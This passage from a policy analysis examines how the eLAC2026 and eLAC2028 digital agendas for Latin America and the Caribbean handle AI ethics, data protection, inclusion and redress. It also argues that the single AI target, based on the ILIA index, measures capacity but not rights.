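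None of these five contains its own safeguards or refers back to objective 10. The omission matters most in objective 11, because a mistake by an AI system in health or education could deprive someone of treatment or a school place. Governments presumably meant the ethical rules to apply there too, but they did not require such rules to be in place before AI is used in public services.

### Personal data, public data and inclusion

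In objective 6, governments commit to developing "solid frameworks and governance mechanisms" for data protection and to explaining clearly how to comply with them. The objective does not mention an independent supervisory authority or a person's right to see, correct or delete their data. Some countries already have such institutions, including Brazil, which sent an official from its data protection authority to Santiago. The objective does not require other countries to create them, and it sets no minimum standard.

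Objective 37 covers government-held data. It promotes information-sharing and "interoperability", systems' ability to exchange data, while requiring privacy and security. These aims can conflict. Connected systems spare people from submitting the same document to several offices, but they also let a ministry combine records that people supplied for different purposes. The objective sets no limit on such reuse, so it leaves open whether an agency could use a health record to decide on someone's benefits.

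On inclusion, objective 27 commits governments to address "structural, systemic and social barriers" to the digital empowerment of women and children and to their participation in the digital economy. Objective 30 provides for full access to digital technologies for people with disabilities and vulnerable groups. It calls for international policies and standards, which gives outsiders something to check. Both objectives are mainly about access to technology and its benefits. Objective 10 covers biased treatment by AI systems, which can harm even people who have a good connection and a suitable device.

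The 38 objectives omit three specific references from earlier agendas: free expression and content in indigenous languages, which were in eLAC2020, and community networks, which eLAC2024 recommended. The "fundamental freedoms" in objective 10 and the "vulnerable population groups" in objective 30 may cover the first two, but in vaguer terms. The omission of free expression is notable because objective 29, on disinformation and extremism, calls for mechanisms to prevent the spread of "false, harmful and illegal content". False statements are often lawful, and the objective does not specify who would decide what is false. It also promotes education on the media and human rights, but that would not help someone whose lawful post was removed.

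### One AI target out of ten

The eLAC2026 target table lists the commitments that governments agreed to measure. Four of the ten targets concern network coverage, take-up or speed. Only one concerns AI, and it aims to raise the number of countries ranked as "pioneers" in the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) from three to six.

| Objective | What governments undertake to do | Nearest target for 2026 |
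|---|---|---|
| 6 | Protect personal data | None |
| 7 | Coordinate digital policy with business, academia, the technical community and civil society | None |
| 10 | Establish ethical rules for AI | Six ILIA pioneers, indirectly |
| 11 and 14 | Use AI and other emerging technologies | Six ILIA pioneers |
| 12 | Invest in AI research, education and training | Six ILIA pioneers; advanced digital skills for 20% of the population |
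| 13 and 15 | Collaborate internationally; share models and data | Six ILIA pioneers, at most indirectly |
| 27 | Remove barriers facing women and children | None; the skills targets are not split by sex |
| 30 | Ensure access for people with disabilities and vulnerable groups | None; the network targets are general |
| 37 | Govern public data | 20 countries improving their rank in a UN index of digital government, indirectly |

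No target directly measures rights, bias, redress or participation. The targets for skills and networks come closest to measuring inclusion, but they are regional averages. The share of people with basic digital skills could rise from 45% to the target of 50% without any improvement among older people or people with disabilities.

Governments noted that they based the targets on "available information", and some of these subjects are hard to measure. For example, there is no agreed figure for how biased a country's AI systems are. But the cybersecurity target counts countries with a national strategy and aims to raise the number from 17 to 30. Governments could also have counted countries with an independent data protection authority or a procedure for challenging automated decisions. Objective 8 commits them to improve indicators and assess the impact of policies, so a later agenda could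 include such counts.

### What ILIA measures

ECLAC and CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, produce the index. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), a report on the fourth edition, lists the index's three dimensions: enabling factors; research, development and adoption; and governance. The index covers 20 countries and compares them with Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore.

Most of the results TeleSemana reported are about capacity. Brazil has roughly nine-tenths of the region's computing capacity for AI, but Germany has 29 times as much as Brazil. About 65% of the 20 countries have at least one specialised AI research centre, up seven percentage points from the previous edition. All 20 offer master's degrees in AI, 14 offer doctorates, and 11 have put AI in their curricula. Uruguay leads in adoption at all three levels of company the index measures.

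The 2026 edition also covers whether people can afford paid generative AI tools and gives more detail on gender gaps. The index therefore measures some aspects of inclusion, although the eLAC target does not treat inclusion separately.

Rights would fit best under governance. But even if that dimension covered bias, redress and participation thoroughly, the target would not measure progress on them, because the ranking combines governance with two other dimensions. A country could presumably rise by buying processors and training researchers while its protections stayed weak. It could also improve its protections and remain outside the leading group because it had little computing power. A target based on the governance score alone would be more informative, provided that score covered bias, redress and participation.

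The target is also a poor measure for the region as a whole, because at least 13 of the 33 countries that eLAC2026 counts in the region cannot contribute to it. ECLAC and CENIA have also added countries and measures to the index, which complicates comparison with the 2023 baseline.

Governments have probably missed the target. Chile (71.4 points), Brazil (68.4) and Uruguay (67) lead the 2026 ranking, as they did in earlier editions. Colombia (56.8), Costa Rica (56) and Argentina (55.6) follow. TeleSemana did not give the number of pioneers, but the ten-point gap after third place suggests there are still three. Seven countries, including Paraguay, Guatemala and Bolivia, scored below 35.

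### eLAC2028 and digital sovereignty

The agenda that governments adopted on 2 December 2026 gives AI a more central role. According to a Deutsche Welle report carried by 24 Horas, it is called the "Digital and Artificial Intelligence Agenda" and has 36 objectives, two fewer than eLAC2026. These are meant to improve the conditions for building AI infrastructure and to address the economic and social changes that AI brings. Rodríguez said the aim was to produce value from technology instead of only consuming it.

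Much of this continues earlier policy, and the change seems to be mostly in emphasis. Under eLAC2026, governments had already committed to invest in data centres and processing power for AI (objective 3) and to develop computing capacity "with a view to strengthening digital sovereignty" (objective 19).

Marco Llinás, the ECLAC division head, described digital sovereignty as a country's capacity to make its own decisions about technology. In his view, governments should be able to make informed choices when buying AI, choose among several suppliers and avoid depending on any one of them. He thought the region could use its cheap, clean energy to attract data centres, but he wanted countries to have some ability to manage the data as well as provide the land.

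This kind of sovereignty concerns a country's control over data in relation to foreign companies and other states. It is different from data protection, which safeguards people against misuse by anyone who holds their data, including their own government. Local control could help individuals if it brought their data within reach of a national court or regulator. But it would also give the state more access to that data, which might leave people worse off in a country with weak protections.

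It is not yet clear what changed on rights, data and inclusion between eLAC2026 and eLAC2028, because the coverage does not reproduce the relevant objectives or mention a new set of targets. Three of the eight conference sessions were close to these subjects. ECLAC presented five documents there, with titles that refer to capturing value from AI, its adoption by companies, progress in digital transformation, digital skills and high-performance computing. None of the titles refers to rights or data protection. Titles are weak evidence of an agenda's contents, but they indicate where the secretariat had concentrated its analysis.

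### ECLAC's case for investment and adoption

ECLAC's main reply to the objection that this emphasis is too economic is that the region's problem is low productivity, and that it is using AI without building much of it. ABC Color's *Avance de la IA impulsa debate sobre soberanía digital durante la Asamblea* (2026) cites figures from the 2025 edition of ILIA showing that Latin America and the Caribbean account for 14% of global visits to AI tools but receive 1.12% of global investment in AI. The two shares wouldn't be expected to match exactly, but a twelvefold difference is hard to dismiss.

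The argument has been consistent since the Santiago conference, where Llinás presented ECLAC's *The Transformative Potential of Digital Technologies and Artificial Intelligence*, a position document whose recommendations aimed at "real, sustainable uptake" of digital technologies. In *Impacto económico de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, a report for ECLAC, Jung and Katz modelled AI's effect on different countries' economies and examined what prevents them from benefiting fully, including shortfalls in investment and skills. When the 2026 index came out, ECLAC and CENIA advised the region to "advance in the appropriation" of AI, according to ABC Color's *Cepal dice que la región debe "avanzar en apropiación" de la IA* (2026). This means getting more of AI's economic value, which the position paper for São Paulo also recommended. Three days after the São Paulo conference closed,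 Jornal de Brasília's *América Latina perde a chance de usar IA para superar armadilha* (2026) reported ECLAC's warning that the region was missing its chance to use AI to escape low productivity.

This is a serious argument for government investment in AI, and capacity matters for rights too. A ministry without technical staff cannot examine the systems it buys, and one with only one possible supplier cannot easily insist on disclosure. But the case for investment does not justify leaving safeguards out of the AI target. ECLAC could promote computing capacity and still ask governments to report how many countries let people appeal against automated decisions.

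### Criticism aimed at eLAC's own text

Pisanty's two complaints about eLAC2020 were directed at eLAC itself, and both can be checked against eLAC2026. None of eLAC2026's 38 objectives mentions net neutrality either. Objective 9 promotes competition and innovation, and objective 22 opposes monopolistic practices, but they are not a substitute because an operator could favour some internet traffic without being a monopoly.

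His other complaint, about the lack of limits on states' use of personal data, applies only partly to eLAC2026. Objective 6 does not exempt governments, and objective 37 requires privacy in their own systems. But neither limits what data a state may collect or how long it may keep that data, and objective 37 encourages governments to use data more in their decisions. A stronger focus on sovereignty makes the complaint more relevant because it could put more data under state control.

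Pisanty wrote his message six years before eLAC2026, so it can't show what Derechos Digitales, APC, LACNIC or the Internet Society think of that agenda's AI objectives.

### Wider criticism of AI governance, not directed at eLAC

Digital rights organisations, in Latin America as elsewhere, commonly want public bodies to do four things:

- assess the risks of an AI system before using it;
- disclose that they are using it;
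- give people a way to challenge its decisions;
- consult those whom it is likely to affect.

These are demands on AI policy in general, but they are a reasonable test of eLAC's wording.

eLAC2026 has no provision for assessing individual systems. Objective 8 refers to the impact of "policies, programmes and projects", which could include an AI project, though its subject is the measurement of digital transformation as a whole. On disclosure, objective 10 names transparency without requiring anyone to publish anything. Objective 33 is more useful, as it promotes electronic procurement with "monitoring, citizen oversight and effective accountability". A rights group might use procurement records to find out which AI system a ministry had bought and at what price. They would be less likely to show how the system treated people.

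eLAC2026 falls furthest short on the third demand. None of its objectives provides for appeal, correction or compensation when an AI system causes harm. Objective 31 comes closest because it refers to feedback and accountability in public services, but it would not cover a private employer or bank.

Objective 7 is the main provision on consultation. Governments are to secure "commensurate resources" and maintain "constant dialogue" with the other sectors. The reference to resources is welcome, given how much it costs organisations to follow the process, but the objective does not specify whether any of the money would go to them. It also covers organised sectors, but people affected by an AI system may not belong to any organisation.

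The opening speaker at a session on local AI that LACIGF held in November 2025 raised a different concern, asking how the region could build on its own creativity and local economies and contribute to technology by technical, political and regulatory means. The session was to look first at what already existed in the region, then at the policies that local AI would need and how to connect them with global processes.

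eLAC2026 does fairly well on this point. Objectives 11 and 12 favour local solutions and training suited to local contexts, and objective 15 could let small developers adapt shared models instead of building their own. ECLAC's wish for the region to be more than a consumer of AI is also close to the speaker's concern. The difficulty is again in the target. A country may gain points in ILIA when its companies adopt AI, and an imported system presumably counts as much as one made locally. Nor would local development be enough to satisfy the other demands, because a system built in Montevideo or São Paulo can still be biased, and the person it rejects still needs somewhere to appeal.
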